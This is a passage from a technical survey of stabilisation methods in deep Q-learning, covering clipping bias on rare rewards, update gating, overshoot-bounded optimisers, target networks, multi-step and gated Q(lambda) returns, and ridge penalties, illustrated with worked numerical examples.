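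Adam's limit on large steps is loose as well. RMSProp, a simpler optimiser with the same kind of denominator, adds only a small fraction of each new squared gradient to its running average. After a long run of small gradients, a large gradient is therefore divided by a small denominator. Elsayed and colleagues calculate that with a typical decay of 0.999, the weight can change by up to 31.6 times the nominal step. They also cite several earlier studies that identify Adam as a main source of instability in deep reinforcement learning.

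Reward clipping limits each reward to the range from −1 to 1 before the learner uses it. This keeps the correct values below 1/(1 − γ), so one step size can be used across games with very different scores. It can't make a repelling fixed point attract, because A doesn't depend on the rewards. Clipping also changes the task, because an action that earns 1 twice now looks better than one that earns 10 once. Dividing all rewards by the same number also brings them to a convenient scale, but it preserves their ratios and therefore the ranking of the actions.

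### What a clipped learner makes of a rare reward

In this example, an agent makes one choice and then the episode ends. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise, so its average reward is 1. There is no next state, so there is no bootstrapping, and a table is large enough to store both values.

For the risky action, let q be the current estimate. Without clipping, q settles where the average error is zero:

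0.01 × (100 − q) + 0.99 × (0 − q) = 0, so q = 1

With errors clipped to [−1, 1], the error of nearly 100 counts as 1:

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × (0 − q) = 0, so q = 0.01/0.99 ≈ 0.0101

The agent learns the safe action's value exactly, since its errors are never larger than 0.5, and then rates that action about 50 times as highly as the other one. More data doesn't help, because the clipped learner's estimate for the other action converges to 0.0101. The estimates are also small and steady, so nothing looks wrong from outside.

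The bias arises because the outcomes are lopsided. Minimising squared error gives the mean, minimising absolute error gives the median, and the Huber loss gives an estimate between them. If rewards vary symmetrically around their mean, clipping reduces the noise, as intended, and leaves the estimate at the mean. Here the median is 0, and the estimate is c/99 for a clipping threshold c of up to 99. The agent therefore prefers the risky action only if c exceeds 49.5. A threshold that high would clip almost no errors in an environment with small rewards.

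Gradient-norm clipping is less biased when the program averages the gradients in a batch before clipping, but the program can still choose the wrong action. Suppose every batch holds 32 tries of the risky action and the limit is 1. About 27.5% of batches contain at least one reward of 100, and clipping reduces the average error in each of those to 1. The estimate settles near 0.38, still below 0.5.

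Clipping reduces the effect of rare losses in the same way. Suppose an action gives a reward of 0.5 in 99 cases out of 100 and −100 in the remaining one. Its mean reward is about −0.5, so doing nothing, worth 0, is better. A learner with clipped errors values the action at 0.49 and takes it. Limiting the updates can therefore lead an agent to pass up rare large gains and risk rare large losses.

### Skipping and down-weighting updates

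A gate is a rule that discards an update or reduces its weight when the update looks suspicious. The simplest gate skips every update whose TD error exceeds a threshold. In the example above, a threshold of 1 removes the reward of 100, and the estimate goes to exactly 0.

On the two-state example, the outcome of this gate depends on where the learner starts. At w = 10, both errors exceed 1, so the learner never updates. If it starts at w = 0.1, both errors pass the gate and w grows until it reaches 1.25. Above that point, the gate blocks updates at state 1 while updates at state 2 pull w back down, so the learner keeps updating but w hovers around 1.25, which is a wrong value.

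Large errors can come from the learner's own estimates or from real reward. At w = 10, the error of 8 at state 1 comes entirely from the learner's estimate of state 2 and is the start of a divergence. In the rare-reward example, the error of nearly 100 comes entirely from real reward and is the most informative event in the data. A rule based only on the size of the error treats both cases alike. Prioritised replay favours large errors because the learner can learn more from them, but it raised the rate of soft divergence in the Atari experiments of 2018.

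Gates can use uncertainty instead of error size. A program can train several Q-networks from different starting weights, measure the standard deviation σ of their estimates, and weight each update by 1/(1 + σ²). When σ = 3, an update counts for a tenth as much as it would if the networks agreed. In tabular Q-learning, a weight that depends only on the state and action changes how fast an entry learns but not the value it reaches, because the average error is still zero at the same value. A weight based on the TD error also depends on the outcome, so it changes the value itself. Weighting by disagreement is therefore safer, but it slows learning most in unfamiliar states, where the agent has the most to learn.

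With function approximation, any such weighting also changes D, the share of updates that each state receives, and with it the sign of the eigenvalues. In the two-state example, the error at state 1 is always four times the error at state 2, so a rule that weights updates by one over the error size gives state 1 a fifth of the total weight. That is below the limit of one third, so w shrinks to zero, its correct value. The rule works here because the updates with the larger errors happen to be the harmful ones.

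### Two stabilisers that together never converged

In an actor-critic method, a gate can also act on the actor, the part that chooses the actions, so that it doesn't follow a critic that is badly wrong. One proposal from 1997 updated the actor only when the critic was accurate enough. Parisi, Tangkaratt and colleagues (2018), in *TD-Regularized Actor-Critic Methods*, object that waiting for an accurate critic can take very many samples. They replace the on-off rule with a penalty. The actor normally adjusts its policy to maximise the critic's estimate Q. In their version it maximises

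average of Q − η × average of δ²

so it avoids changes in the policy that would raise the critic's squared TD error. The weight η starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 0.1% with each update of the policy.

The experiment used a small control problem with a known solution. The agent observes a point in the plane, moves it, and is penalised for the point's distance from the origin and for the size of the movement. The policy has four parameters. The critic is linear in its features, some of which are cubic and irrelevant to the true values, so it tends to overfit. Each method ran 50 times for 12,000 steps.

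The basic method, deterministic policy gradient (DPG), diverged in 24 runs, and TD3, an improved version, diverged in 2. TD3 takes the lower of two critics' estimates for its targets, adds noise to the actions in those targets, and updates the policy only at every second step. DPG with the penalty never diverged and found the optimal policy in every run. Parisi and colleagues then added the penalty to TD3. This combination never diverged either, but it also never converged within the 12,000 steps, because its policy updates were too small for the parameters to reach the optimum.

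By the middle of training, the critic's TD error was close to zero, so there was little error left to protect the policy from. Parisi and colleagues suspected that the delay in the policy updates was the problem and removed it. TD3 with the penalty then converged in every run. Without the penalty, removing the delay increased the number of diverging runs from 2 to 6, so the delay helps TD3 on its own but harms it when combined with the penalty. Part of the reason may be that the penalty's weight, η, shrinks with each policy update. Updating the policy every second step halves the number of updates and also makes the penalty fade half as fast, which keeps the updates small for longer.

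Twelve thousand steps is a short limit, and the combination might have solved the task with more time. But judged only by how often it diverged, it would have rated as highly as the method that solved the task every time.

A penalty on TD errors might also teach the agent to stay where its predictions are easy. Parisi and colleagues tested this by adding observation noise that was strongest near the goal, at the origin, so that the agent could avoid large errors by staying away from it. A version of the method with stochastic policies found the optimal policy in all 50 runs with the penalty, while 6 runs diverged without it. This is reassuring, although the task is simple and η decays towards zero, which leaves the agent free to approach the goal later.

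In one of their measurements, the critic initially estimated its TD error at about 100,000 when the true figure was 250,000. This is a problem for any gate that relies on the learner's estimate of its errors, because the gate is too permissive when those errors are largest.

### Bounding the effect of an update on the prediction

A fixed threshold on δ ignores how strongly the network responds. The same error of 1 can change an estimate by a thousandth or by a thousand, depending on the gradient. Mahmood and colleagues proposed in 2012, for supervised learning, to measure the response directly. If δ is the error before an update and δ₊ the error on the same transition afterwards, the effective step size is

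ξ = (δ − δ₊)/δ

A ξ of 0.05 means the update removed 5% of the error, and a ξ of 1 means it removed all of it. If ξ is above 1, the update overshot and the error changed sign. A program can try a step, compute ξ, and retry with a smaller step size α until ξ is below a maximum such as 0.05.

For updates at state 2 of the example, ξ = 0.4α. The step size of 6 that made w oscillate gives ξ = 2.4, so the test rejects it. At state 1, a step size of 0.1 moves w from 10 to 10.8 and increases the error from 8 to 8.64, because the target rises faster than the estimate. Here ξ is −0.08, and it stays negative for any α, so it is always below the test's positive maximum. The test therefore accepts every step at state 1, even though these steps move w in the wrong direction, because it only limits overshoot.

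Elsayed and colleagues adapted the idea to streaming deep reinforcement learning, in which the learner uses each transition once and then discards it, with no replay buffer, batches or target network. Steps that are too long are especially dangerous in this setting. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) points out that successive gradients are highly correlated, so their errors don't average out as they do in a batch of random samples.

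Their agent for discrete actions, Stream Q(λ), multiplies each TD error δ by an eligibility trace z, a fading sum of recent gradients, so that the error also corrects the estimates for the states that led up to it. The update is w ← w + αδz. After each step the trace becomes γλz plus the new gradient, and it resets to zero whenever the agent takes an exploratory action.

Trying several steps per transition would be slow, so Elsayed and colleagues derive a bound. To first order, ξ = α z · (∇Q(s, a) − γ∇Q(s′, b)), where b is the best-looking action at s′. If no entry of the bracket is larger than 1 in size, ξ is at most α‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of the trace. Their optimiser, overshooting-bounded gradient descent (ObGD), adds two safety factors and uses the step

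α′ = α / max(1, ακ max(1, |δ|) ‖z‖₁)

with α = 1 and κ = 2. If ‖z‖₁ = 10 and δ = 0.5, the step is 1/20. If δ = 50, it is 1/1,000.

When the bound is active, the update α′δz equals z/(κ‖z‖₁) times δ clipped to [−1, 1], so ObGD clips the TD error and has the same bias. In the rare-reward example, the risky action's estimated value in a table trained with ObGD again averages 0.0101. Stream Q(λ) also divides rewards by a running standard deviation, which is about 10 for the risky action alone. This raises the estimate to about 0.1 in the original units, but the agent still prefers the certain reward of 0.5.

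Elsayed and colleagues' agents nevertheless learned a good deal, using one set of hyperparameters for all tasks. On small versions of Atari games, Stream Q(λ) did about as well as DQN, the standard deep Q-learning agent with replay. Older streaming methods learned there too, so results on those games are weak evidence of stability. On the full game Enduro, Stream Q(λ) scored higher than DQN with far less memory and computation. The related actor-critic agent kept improving over 20 million steps on simulated robots, while PPO, a popular method that learns from batches, got worse in every task in the comparison. Rising returns are good evidence that an agent hasn't stopped updating. They don't show how much the bounded step contributed, because the agents also normalise their layers and inputs and start with most weights at zero.

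*Squeezing More from the Stream* describes ObGD's bound as a good candidate for the largest stable step size. In their 2026 revision, Elsayed and colleagues give a reason to doubt this in large networks. All weights share one step size, which shrinks as ‖z‖₁ grows. If the trace has d entries of equal size, an error of 1 or more moves each weight by 1/(κd). With κ = 2, that is 0.00005 for 10,000 weights and 0.0000005 for a million. Some shrinkage is appropriate because changing more weights has a larger combined effect on the prediction. But the bound adds up the absolute contributions as if none cancelled, so it probably makes steps smaller than necessary, especially in larger networks.

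The revision replaces ObGD with an optimiser that bounds each weight separately. For each weight, let u be the corresponding entry of δz. The optimiser keeps a slowly decaying maximum v and scales the update by it:

v ← max(βv, |u|), then w ← w + αu/v

The optimiser adds a tiny constant to v to avoid division by zero. Since v is never smaller than |u|, no weight moves by more than α in one update. Unlike RMSProp, the optimiser adjusts fully for a spike in the same update.

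This changes the result for the rare reward. Each reward of 100 sets v to about 99, and v barely decays during the hundred or so tries until the next one. Large and small errors therefore keep nearly their true proportions, and the estimate settles close to 1, so the agent picks the better action. Learning is slow, however. In a table with the step size of 0.0003 that Elsayed and colleagues use for Atari, the estimate needs about 330,000 tries to get two thirds of the way to its final value. (A network changes many weights at once and can be faster.) With their β of 0.99995, v halves in about 13,900 steps. If rewards come much less often than that, v shrinks in between and some of the bias returns. A meaningless outlier also slows learning. After a spike 100 times the usual size, the weight learns more slowly for some 92,000 steps.

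Elsayed and colleagues evaluated the revised agents on 58 Atari games and 50 control tasks. They chose the Atari settings beforehand using the smaller games, so the settings weren't tuned on the full games. They also ran the Q-learning agent on a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory, where it learned a version of Pong from images with a network of 4,539 weights. Methods that store their data still have an advantage in control, where PPO or soft actor-critic, with their usual amounts of stored data, scored best on 31 of the 50 tasks. The revision also changed the algorithms, training budgets and scoring, so comparing its scores with the earlier ones doesn't isolate the effect of the new optimiser.

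### Predicting values by classification

A different loss can bound the gradient without giving large errors less weight. The program divides the range of possible values into bins, and the network outputs a probability for each bin instead of a single number. The estimate is the average of the bin positions, weighted by these probabilities. For training, the program also turns each target into probabilities. With bins at 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 100, a target of 0.5 becomes 75% at 0 and 25% at 2, which gives a weighted average of 0.5.

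The loss is the cross-entropy −Σ tᵢ log pᵢ, where tᵢ is the target's probability for bin i and pᵢ the network's. The network computes its probabilities from one raw score per bin, and the gradient with respect to score i is simply pᵢ − tᵢ. Each of these lies between −1 and 1, and their absolute values add up to at most 2, whether the target is 2 or 100 away from the estimate. (The gradient with respect to the weights can still be large if the scores react strongly to them.)

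The loss is smallest when the predicted probabilities equal the average target probabilities. For the risky action, these are 99% at 0 and 1% at 100, so the estimate is 1 and the agent prefers this action to the certain 0.5. Clipping changes the estimate because it limits the error. With this loss, each bin's position gives the size of the reward, so the learner only needs to learn how often each bin occurs, which it can do with a bounded gradient.

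The method goes back to C51, a 2017 DeepMind agent that learns the whole distribution of returns. In 2024 Jesse Farebrother and colleagues applied its loss to learning only the average return, spreading each target smoothly over several neighbouring bins. They found that this loss beat squared error on Atari games, robotic manipulation and chess without search, among other tasks, and that its advantage grew with larger networks. They attribute most of the gain to the loss's tolerance of noisy and shifting targets.

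Like clipping, bounded gradients don't correct the direction of an update, so the estimates can still drift upwards until they approach the top of the range. Another weakness is that someone has to choose the range in advance. C51 used 51 bins from −10 to 10. If the program moves targets outside that range to the nearest end, the reward of 100 counts as 10, the estimate for the risky action is 0.1, and the agent again takes the certain 0.5.

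## Changing the bootstrap target: target networks and multi-step returns

In the two-state example, every update that raises w also raises both targets, so the next update raises w again. A target network interrupts this loop by computing the targets from an older copy of the weights. A multi-step return weakens the loop by relying less on the learner's own estimate.

### Hard copies and soft averages

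With hard copying, the program keeps two sets of weights, the online weights w and the target weights w̄, and repeats two steps:

1. Copy w into w̄.
2. Make K updates to w. Each update moves Q_w(s, a) towards r + γ max_b Q_w̄(s′, b), which doesn't change until the next copy.

The K updates form an inner loop of ordinary regression. With linear features and a small enough step size, they can't diverge, because the matrix that governs them, ΦᵀDΦ, has only positive eigenvalues when the features are linearly independent. The copies form an outer loop that approximates value iteration, which recalculates all values at once from the previous ones. When values are stored in a table, each exact round of value iteration multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

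With function approximation, a perfect inner loop can still make the error larger. Suppose the program freezes the two-state example at w̄ = 10. Both targets are then 0.9 × 20 = 18, but the estimates are w and 2w, so they can't both equal 18. Minimising (18 − w)² + (18 − 2w)² gives w = 10.8. In general, fitting fully to each frozen target multiplies the weight by 6γ/5, or 1.08 for γ = 0.9, so the weight doubles about every nine copies. With K = 1,000 that takes about 9,000 updates, compared with 35 without a target network at α = 0.1. The divergence is much slower, but it occurs for the same discounts, those above 5/6.

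Soft averaging moves the target weights a little after every update:

w̄ ← τw + (1 − τ)w̄

With τ = 0.005, the old weights lose half their influence in about 138 updates. Updating the target network gradually avoids the sudden change in the targets at each hard copy, but it doesn't prevent divergence in the two-state example either. With α = 0.1, w still doubles about every 1,760 updates.

### The cost of delay

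Suppose an agent walks through a chain of 100 states and receives its only reward at the end. It stores its estimates in a table and computes one-step targets from a copy of that table, which it refreshes every 10,000 updates. Before the first refresh, only the last state's target includes the reward. Each refresh lets the reward affect the estimate one state further back, so it affects the first state's estimate only after the 99th refresh, about a million updates into training.

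Without a target network, random replay of the 100 transitions would take about 10,000 updates on average to propagate information about the reward back to the start. This assumes a step size of 1, which is safe in a deterministic chain. A neural network can propagate the information faster because similar states share weights.

For most of those million updates, the estimates near the start and their TD errors are exactly 0, so the delay would not show up in the size of the values or in the training loss.

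### Why the best period grows during training

Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, worked out how long the period should be when the estimates are in a table. (They call K a frequency, although it counts the updates between copies, so their "increasing frequency" means rarer copies.) Their starting point is a bound on the largest error E after each period:

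new E ≤ γ × old E + fitting error

The fitting error is the error that remains after the inner loop because rewards and transitions are noisy. With a suitable step size, it shrinks like 1/√K.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the fitting error is 10/√K. With K = 100, each period removes a tenth of the old error and adds a fitting error of 1, so an error of 100 falls to 91, but an error of 10 stays at 10. With K = 10,000, the error can fall to 1, but each period takes a hundred times as long. Short periods are therefore better at first, when the error is large, and long periods are better near the end. Fitting errors from early periods also matter less, since every later period shrinks them.

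Weissmann and colleagues minimise the total number of updates needed for a given final error ε, and find that the period should grow geometrically. In their algorithm, K is proportional to γ^(−2n/3) after n copies. For γ = 0.9, that is 7.3% more updates per period, so the period doubles about every ten copies. (Their detailed theorem uses (1 + γ)/2 in place of γ, which gives 3.5%.)

Up to constant factors, the number of samples needed is

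- with the best fixed period: log(1/((1 − γ)ε)) / (ξ²(1 − γ)⁴ ε² log(2/(1 + γ)))
- with a growing period: 1 / (ξ²(1 − γ)⁵ ε²)

Here ξ is a lower limit on the probability that the learner updates any given state-action pair at each step. As γ approaches 1, log(2/(1 + γ)) approaches (1 − γ)/2, so the two bounds differ mainly by the logarithm in the first numerator. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that logarithm is about 7. Both are upper bounds, and each schedule is proved nearly optimal relative to the same error bound. A fixed period might do better in practice than its bound suggests.

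The experiments show a larger difference between fixed and growing periods than the theory requires. One experiment used a four-by-four grid with 52 state-action pairs, where rewards in one region were 2.0 or −2.1 with equal probability. The region is slightly worse than ordinary squares on average, but a learner that overestimates its value goes there. With γ = 0.9, fixed periods of 1,000 and 10,000 updates left a large error, and only a fixed period of 100,000 brought the largest error down to about 0.1. Growing periods gave the lowest final errors. These results are consistent with the amount of noise in the rewards. In 1,000 updates, the learner tries each pair about 19 times, which leaves a random error of roughly 0.5 in the noisy region, while the best action at the start is worth only 0.46.

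Even with a growing period, the starting value had to be chosen sensibly. With γ = 0.95, a schedule that started at 1,000 could still end with a substantial error, while schedules that started at 10,000 or 100,000 kept improving. The step size also restarted at 1 after each copy and then declined, so longer periods ended with smaller steps, and the experiment tests the combined effect of period and step size.

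Weissmann and colleagues also trained a deep Q-network on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Growing periods made training steadier when the initial period was short and did no harm when it was long. Their theory covers only tabular Q-learning, and to stay close to it they used plain gradient descent instead of Adam. The result may therefore not carry over to the usual setup.

Copying the target network less often also slows the spread of new value information, but the schedule's growth rate depends on the horizon. With γ = 0.99, the period grows by only 0.67% per copy. In the chain of 100 states, 100 periods would take about 142,000 updates if the first lasted 1,000, compared with 100,000 if the period stayed fixed.

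### Target networks can cure divergence or cause it

A target network can turn divergence into convergence when the learner has two weights, but not when it has a single weight and takes small steps. Suppose a learner with weights u and v makes 90% of its updates at state X, whose value it estimates as u, and 10% at state Y, whose value it estimates as v. X leads to a state with an estimate of 2(u + v), and Y leads to one with an estimate of −2(u + v). The learner never updates at those next states, all rewards are zero, and γ = 0.9. Without a target network, the weights spiral outwards for every positive step size. If the learner instead fits frozen targets fully before each copy, weights of 10 and 0 become 18 and −18 at the first copy. These sum to 0, so the next targets are all 0, and both weights reach their correct value of 0 at the second copy.

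A target network can also make a convergent learner diverge. Suppose that, in the two-state example, the estimate at state 2 is −2w instead of 2w and state 1 receives 95% of the updates. Without a target network, each averaged update multiplies w by 1 − 2.68α, so w converges to 0 for any reasonable step size. Fitting fully to each set of frozen targets multiplies w by −1.33, so w goes from 10 to −13.3 and then to 17.7. With α = 0.1, the learner converges if the target network is refreshed at least every 15 updates and diverges if the period is longer.

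Piché, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization*, explain this by splitting the update into two parts. For linear features and a fixed policy, an update with a target network equals the ordinary update plus

α γΦᵀDPΦ(w̄ − w)

The extra term normally pulls w towards the frozen weights, which slows learning. But if the matrix ΦᵀDPΦ has a negative eigenvalue, the term pushes w away from them along the corresponding eigenvector. Leaving out the factor α, the coefficient of (w̄ − w) is 2.7 in the original two-state example and −1.53 in the variation.

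To see how common this is, Piché and colleagues mapped every combination of features and sampling shares for a problem with two states and one weight, with a discount of 0.995 and a period of 10,000. The target network slowed both convergence and divergence in most of the map. It also created new regions of divergence, including some where nearly all the updates came from one state. They think a target network is unlikely to stabilise an otherwise unstable learner, and they prove that it can't with a single weight and long periods.

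*Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) gives conditions under which they do, even as the greedy policy changes. Each policy has its own matrix, which turns the error before an update into the error after it, so the matrix can change from step to step. Switching between matrices can make the error grow even if repeating any one of them would shrink it. For example, if one update turns errors (x, y) into (2y, 0) and another turns them into (0, 2x), repeating either update removes all the error within two steps, but alternating them can double the error at every step. Lee therefore uses the joint spectral radius, the fastest growth per step that any sequence of the matrices can sustain.

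For very long copying periods, the relevant matrices are γ(ΦᵀDΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀDPΦ, one for each deterministic policy. If their joint spectral radius is below one and the step size is small enough for the inner regression to converge, hard copying converges for every sufficiently long period, and soft averaging converges for every sufficiently small positive τ. The example with two weights meets the spectral radius condition, but the two-state example does not, because its only matrix is the number 1.08.

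A separate condition covers learning without a target network, and a problem can meet either condition without the other. Neither guarantees anything about intermediate periods. The limit in Lee's theorem is the exact solution of the equation the linear learner is meant to solve, though that solution is only as accurate as the features allow. Earlier guarantees relied on ridge penalties, projections or truncation and could leave an extra error. The condition is hard to check for a real problem, since even a problem with 20 states and 3 actions per state has about 3.5 billion deterministic policies.

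These results are compatible with the 2018 Atari experiments, in which delayed targets were associated with less soft divergence, because a target network can help in most problems and still be harmful in some.

### Stability with fresher targets

Piché and colleagues propose computing the targets from the current network and using the old copy only to restrain the estimates. Their method, functional regularisation, adds a penalty to the usual squared TD error:

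½(r + γQ_w(s′, b) − Q_w(s, a))² + (κ/2)(Q_w(s, a) − Q_w̄(s, a))²

Here b is the next action, and the update still treats the target as a constant. The penalty always pulls the estimates towards their old values, and its strength κ doesn't depend on the discount. If learning converges without a target network, it also converges with this penalty, provided κ is small enough and the period is long enough.

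For κ = 0.75 and long periods, the table gives the factor by which each copy eventually multiplies the error.

| Example | No target network | Target network | Functional regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, estimates w and 2w | Diverges | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| Two states, estimates w and −2w | Converges | −1.33 | 0.24 |
| Two weights, u and v | Diverges | 0 | 0.43 |

Functional regularisation avoids the divergence that the target network causes in the second example, but it doesn't fix the first. It also saves only a modest amount of time in the chain of 100 states. A reward spreads backwards within a period, but the penalty limits how far each estimate moves. If every inner loop converges, the reward's effect takes an average of κ periods to pass each state. With κ = 0.75 and K = 10,000, most of the effect reaches the start after about 750,000 updates instead of a million.

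Piché and colleagues tested target networks and functional regularisation in an 11-by-11 maze, where they could compute the true values, all between 0 and 1. When half the agent's actions were random, a target network with a period of 10 updates had median errors slightly above 1, a sign of soft divergence. Longer periods helped at first, but with periods beyond 250 updates the errors settled just below 1 and the agent performed badly again. A network that always predicted zero would have about the same error if the largest true value is close to 1, so the long periods probably made learning stable but very limited. With 95% random actions, no period worked well for the target network, while functional regularisation with κ = 2.5 kept improving up to a period of 500. The two methods did about equally well when the agent collected nearly on-policy data.

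Functional regularisation improved DQN's score in all six Atari games tested, for example from 7,321 to 10,118 in Q*bert. It raised double DQN's score in four games but lowered it in the other two, including Seaquest. When Piché and colleagues added it to Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN, it helped in two games, hurt in one and made little difference in three. They tuned κ but left the target networks at their default period, which gives their method an advantage.

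*Deep Q-Learning with Gradient Target Tracking* (Lee, Park and Lee, 2025) trains the target network by gradient descent, adjusting it after every batch so that its predictions move closer to those of the online network. This resembles soft averaging, but it acts on the predictions for sampled states instead of on the weights. In a second version, the two networks learn from each other's targets, and a penalty keeps their predictions close. Both versions converge to the optimal values when those values are stored in a table. On small control tasks they performed about as well as DQN overall and were slightly less sensitive to their settings. They often learned faster early on but then collapsed, so the fresher targets brought back some of the instability that the delay had prevented. Lee and colleagues attribute the collapses to overshooting in the target's updates.

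Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026), in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, keep the ordinary target network but change which transitions the learner trains on. For each transition, their program computes the TD error δ̄ with the target network and the TD error δ with the online network. The transition scores 1 if both errors have the same sign and δ is at least as large in size. Otherwise its score is

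|δ| / (|δ| + |δ − δ̄|)

If δ̄ = 2, the score is 0.5 when δ = 1 and 0.25 when δ = −1. The program samples more transitions than it needs and trains on those with the highest scores. Each hard copy resets all scores to 1, so the program doesn't neglect any transition for long.

Pleiss and colleagues justify this by measuring how the weights move between copies on four small Atari-like games. In 97.8% of their measurements, the online network was closer to the next target network than the current target network was, and on average its distance to the next target was about a third smaller. This is weak evidence that the updates were heading in a useful direction, because a random walk in many dimensions would give almost the same reduction. After a fraction u of the period between copies, a random walk's distance to its endpoint would be √(1 − u) of the distance from start to end, which averages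 two thirds over the period.

An update can also be wrong when the networks agree. Suppose that w̄ = 10 and w = 10.5 in the original two-state example. At state 1, δ̄ is 7.5 and δ is 8.4, so the score is 1. At state 2, δ̄ is −3 and δ is −2.1, so the score is 0.7. The program would therefore favour updates at state 1, which drive the divergence.

On ten Atari games, the method nevertheless raised the median peak score by 38% with no tuning and less than 4% more running time. Performance can collapse after the peak, so this is better evidence of faster learning than of stability.

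*Memory Merge DQN* (Ly, Dazeley and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the target network by averaging several recent copies of the online network. For each parameter, the average gives more weight to copies in which that parameter affects the Q-values more strongly. If a parameter is 1 in an older copy and 2 in the newest, with sensitivities of 3 and 1, its merged value is (3 × 1 + 1 × 2)/4 = 1.25. A small extra term favours the newest copy. The target is therefore older on average than a fresh hard copy, but it changes less abruptly.

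In runs of 10 million steps with four random seeds, this method came first in more Atari games than any competitor. Ly and colleagues' summary lists wins over DQN, a version of DQN that averages the predictions of old networks, and PQN, which normalises its layers instead of using a target network. The summary doesn't list a win over DQN with layer normalisation. That comparison matters most, because their method uses layer normalisation and a different activation function, while their plain DQN has neither.

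The target network can also keep a frozen copy of only the last layer and share all earlier layers with the online network. Théo Vincent and colleagues proposed this in 2025 to narrow the gap between agents with and without target networks. In a standard DQN with 18 actions, the last layer has about 9,000 of the 1.7 million weights, so storing a second copy of it takes almost no memory. The targets respond immediately to changes in the shared layers, so part of the feedback loop remains. If the features never change, as in the two-state example, this method is the same as a full target network, and the weight still grows by 8% each time the last layer is copied.

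### Multi-step returns

An n-step return adds up n real rewards before it bootstraps:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ max_b Q(sₙ, b)

With n-step returns, the learner's own estimate has a weight of γⁿ instead of γ. In the two-state example, this changes A from (5 − 6γ)/2 to (5 − 6γⁿ)/2. With γ = 0.9 and two-step returns, A is 0.07 instead of −0.2, and w converges to its correct value. A target network with a long period then also works, because each copy multiplies w by 0.97. With γ = 0.99, the example needs returns of at least 19 steps to converge.

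Longer returns also pass reward information back to earlier states faster. In the chain with 100 states and a copy every 10,000 updates, ten-step returns bring the reward to the start in about 100,000 updates instead of a million. Multi-step returns can make up for some of the delay that a target network causes, and they also reduce the bootstrapping that made the target network necessary.

One disadvantage of multi-step returns is noise. If every reward has an independent random error with a variance of 1, the rewards in a ten-step return have a combined variance of about 9.2 for γ = 0.99. The learner needs a smaller learning rate or more data to average this out.

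Off-policy bias is harder to remove, because more data doesn't help. Q-learning estimates the return from acting greedily from the next state on, but a multi-step return includes rewards from the actions the agent actually took. Suppose a path leads past a cliff, where the greedy action at the edge is safe, but 5% of the time the agent takes an exploratory action that reduces its return by 100. Exploration then lowers the average multi-step return by about 5, before discounting. If the safest detour lowers the return by only 2, the detour gets the higher value estimate, although the path is better for an agent that has stopped exploring. The bias can be larger with a replay buffer, which also holds actions from old and possibly much worse policies.

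### Credit after an exploratory action

Instead of choosing a single n, Q(λ) methods mix returns of all lengths. Daley (2026), in *Gated Q-learning*, writes three versions with one formula:

G_t = r_{t+1} + γ[(1 − λ_{t+1})V(s_{t+1}) + λ_{t+1}G_{t+1}]

Here G_t is the target for the action at time t, and V(s) is the highest Q-value in state s. If λ_{t+1} is 0, the target is the ordinary one-step target. If λ_{t+1} is 1, the target uses only what happened next, not the estimate V(s_{t+1}).

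The versions of Q(λ) differ in how they handle exploratory actions. Watkins's Q(λ) (1989) sets λ_{t+1} to 0 if the action at time t + 1 is not greedy, and to a constant λ otherwise. This removes the off-policy bias, but it also stops credit from reaching earlier actions. The streaming agent Stream Q(λ) cuts its traces the same way. Peng's Q(λ) (1996) always uses the constant λ, so the bias remains. Daley's Gated Q(λ) uses λχ after an exploratory action, where χ is between 0 and 1. It is identical to Watkins's version when χ = 0 and to Peng's when χ = 1.

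Importance sampling, the usual correction for off-policy data, can't provide such a compromise. It weights each action by its probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the data. A greedy target policy gives non-greedy actions zero probability, so their weight is zero and the correction cuts the credit just as Watkins's rule does.

Suppose an agent receives no reward on the way to s′, where its best action has an estimate of 10. It takes an exploratory action instead and ends up with a return of −20. With γ = λ = 0.9, Watkins's target for the previous action is 9, which is unaffected by the mistake at s′. Peng's target is −15.3, and the gated target with χ = 0.5 is −3.15. If the exploratory action had led to a return of 30, the targets would be 9, 25.2 and 17.1. In that case Peng's target is the most useful, because the agent has found a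 better action than its current greedy one. Watkins's target for the previous action rises only after the estimate for the new action at s′ exceeds 10.

How much credit each method preserves depends on how often the agent explores. The table shows the average total weight of the TD errors that contribute to one update, before discounting, for an agent with four actions and λ = 0.9. A one-step method has a total weight of 1.

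| Method | 10% random actions | 100% random actions |
|---|---|---|
| Watkins | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| Gated, χ = 0.5 | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| Peng | 10 | 10 |

Early in training, when an epsilon-greedy agent usually explores most, Watkins's method is barely faster than one-step learning. This may explain why several studies that Daley cites found that ignoring the correction often worked better.

Daley proves that the gated update still converges on average in the tabular case, but generally not to the optimal values if χ is above 0. This bias should fade if the agent gradually stops exploring and learns only from recent data, since nearly all actions are then greedy. Old data in a replay buffer would preserve some of the bias.

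His experiment used a random walk with 19 states, adapted so that the agent chooses its direction, and varied the step size, λ and χ. Intermediate values of χ gave faster initial learning than either extreme. He stored the estimates in a table, so the experiment doesn't show whether gating reduces divergence in neural networks. Gating probably would reduce it compared with Watkins's method, because longer returns bootstrap less, but the best χ may differ when the agent learns from a large replay buffer.

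## Limiting the size of the values: weight penalties and truncation

Target networks and multi-step returns change what the learner bootstraps on, but they do not limit the size of its estimates. Penalising the weights or capping the targets can keep the estimates bounded even where a target network alone fails to. The bounded estimates may still be poor, and in some problems they are less accurate than predicting zero everywhere.

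### How a ridge penalty moves the solution

A ridge penalty adds (η/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and η sets the strength. (With plain gradient descent, this is the same as weight decay.) The averaged update becomes

w ← w + α(b − (A + ηI)w)

so the penalty adds η to every eigenvalue of A. If η is large enough, all the eigenvalues have positive real parts and the updates converge for small step sizes. But the fixed point also moves, from A⁻¹b to (A + ηI)⁻¹b, and it approaches zero as η grows.

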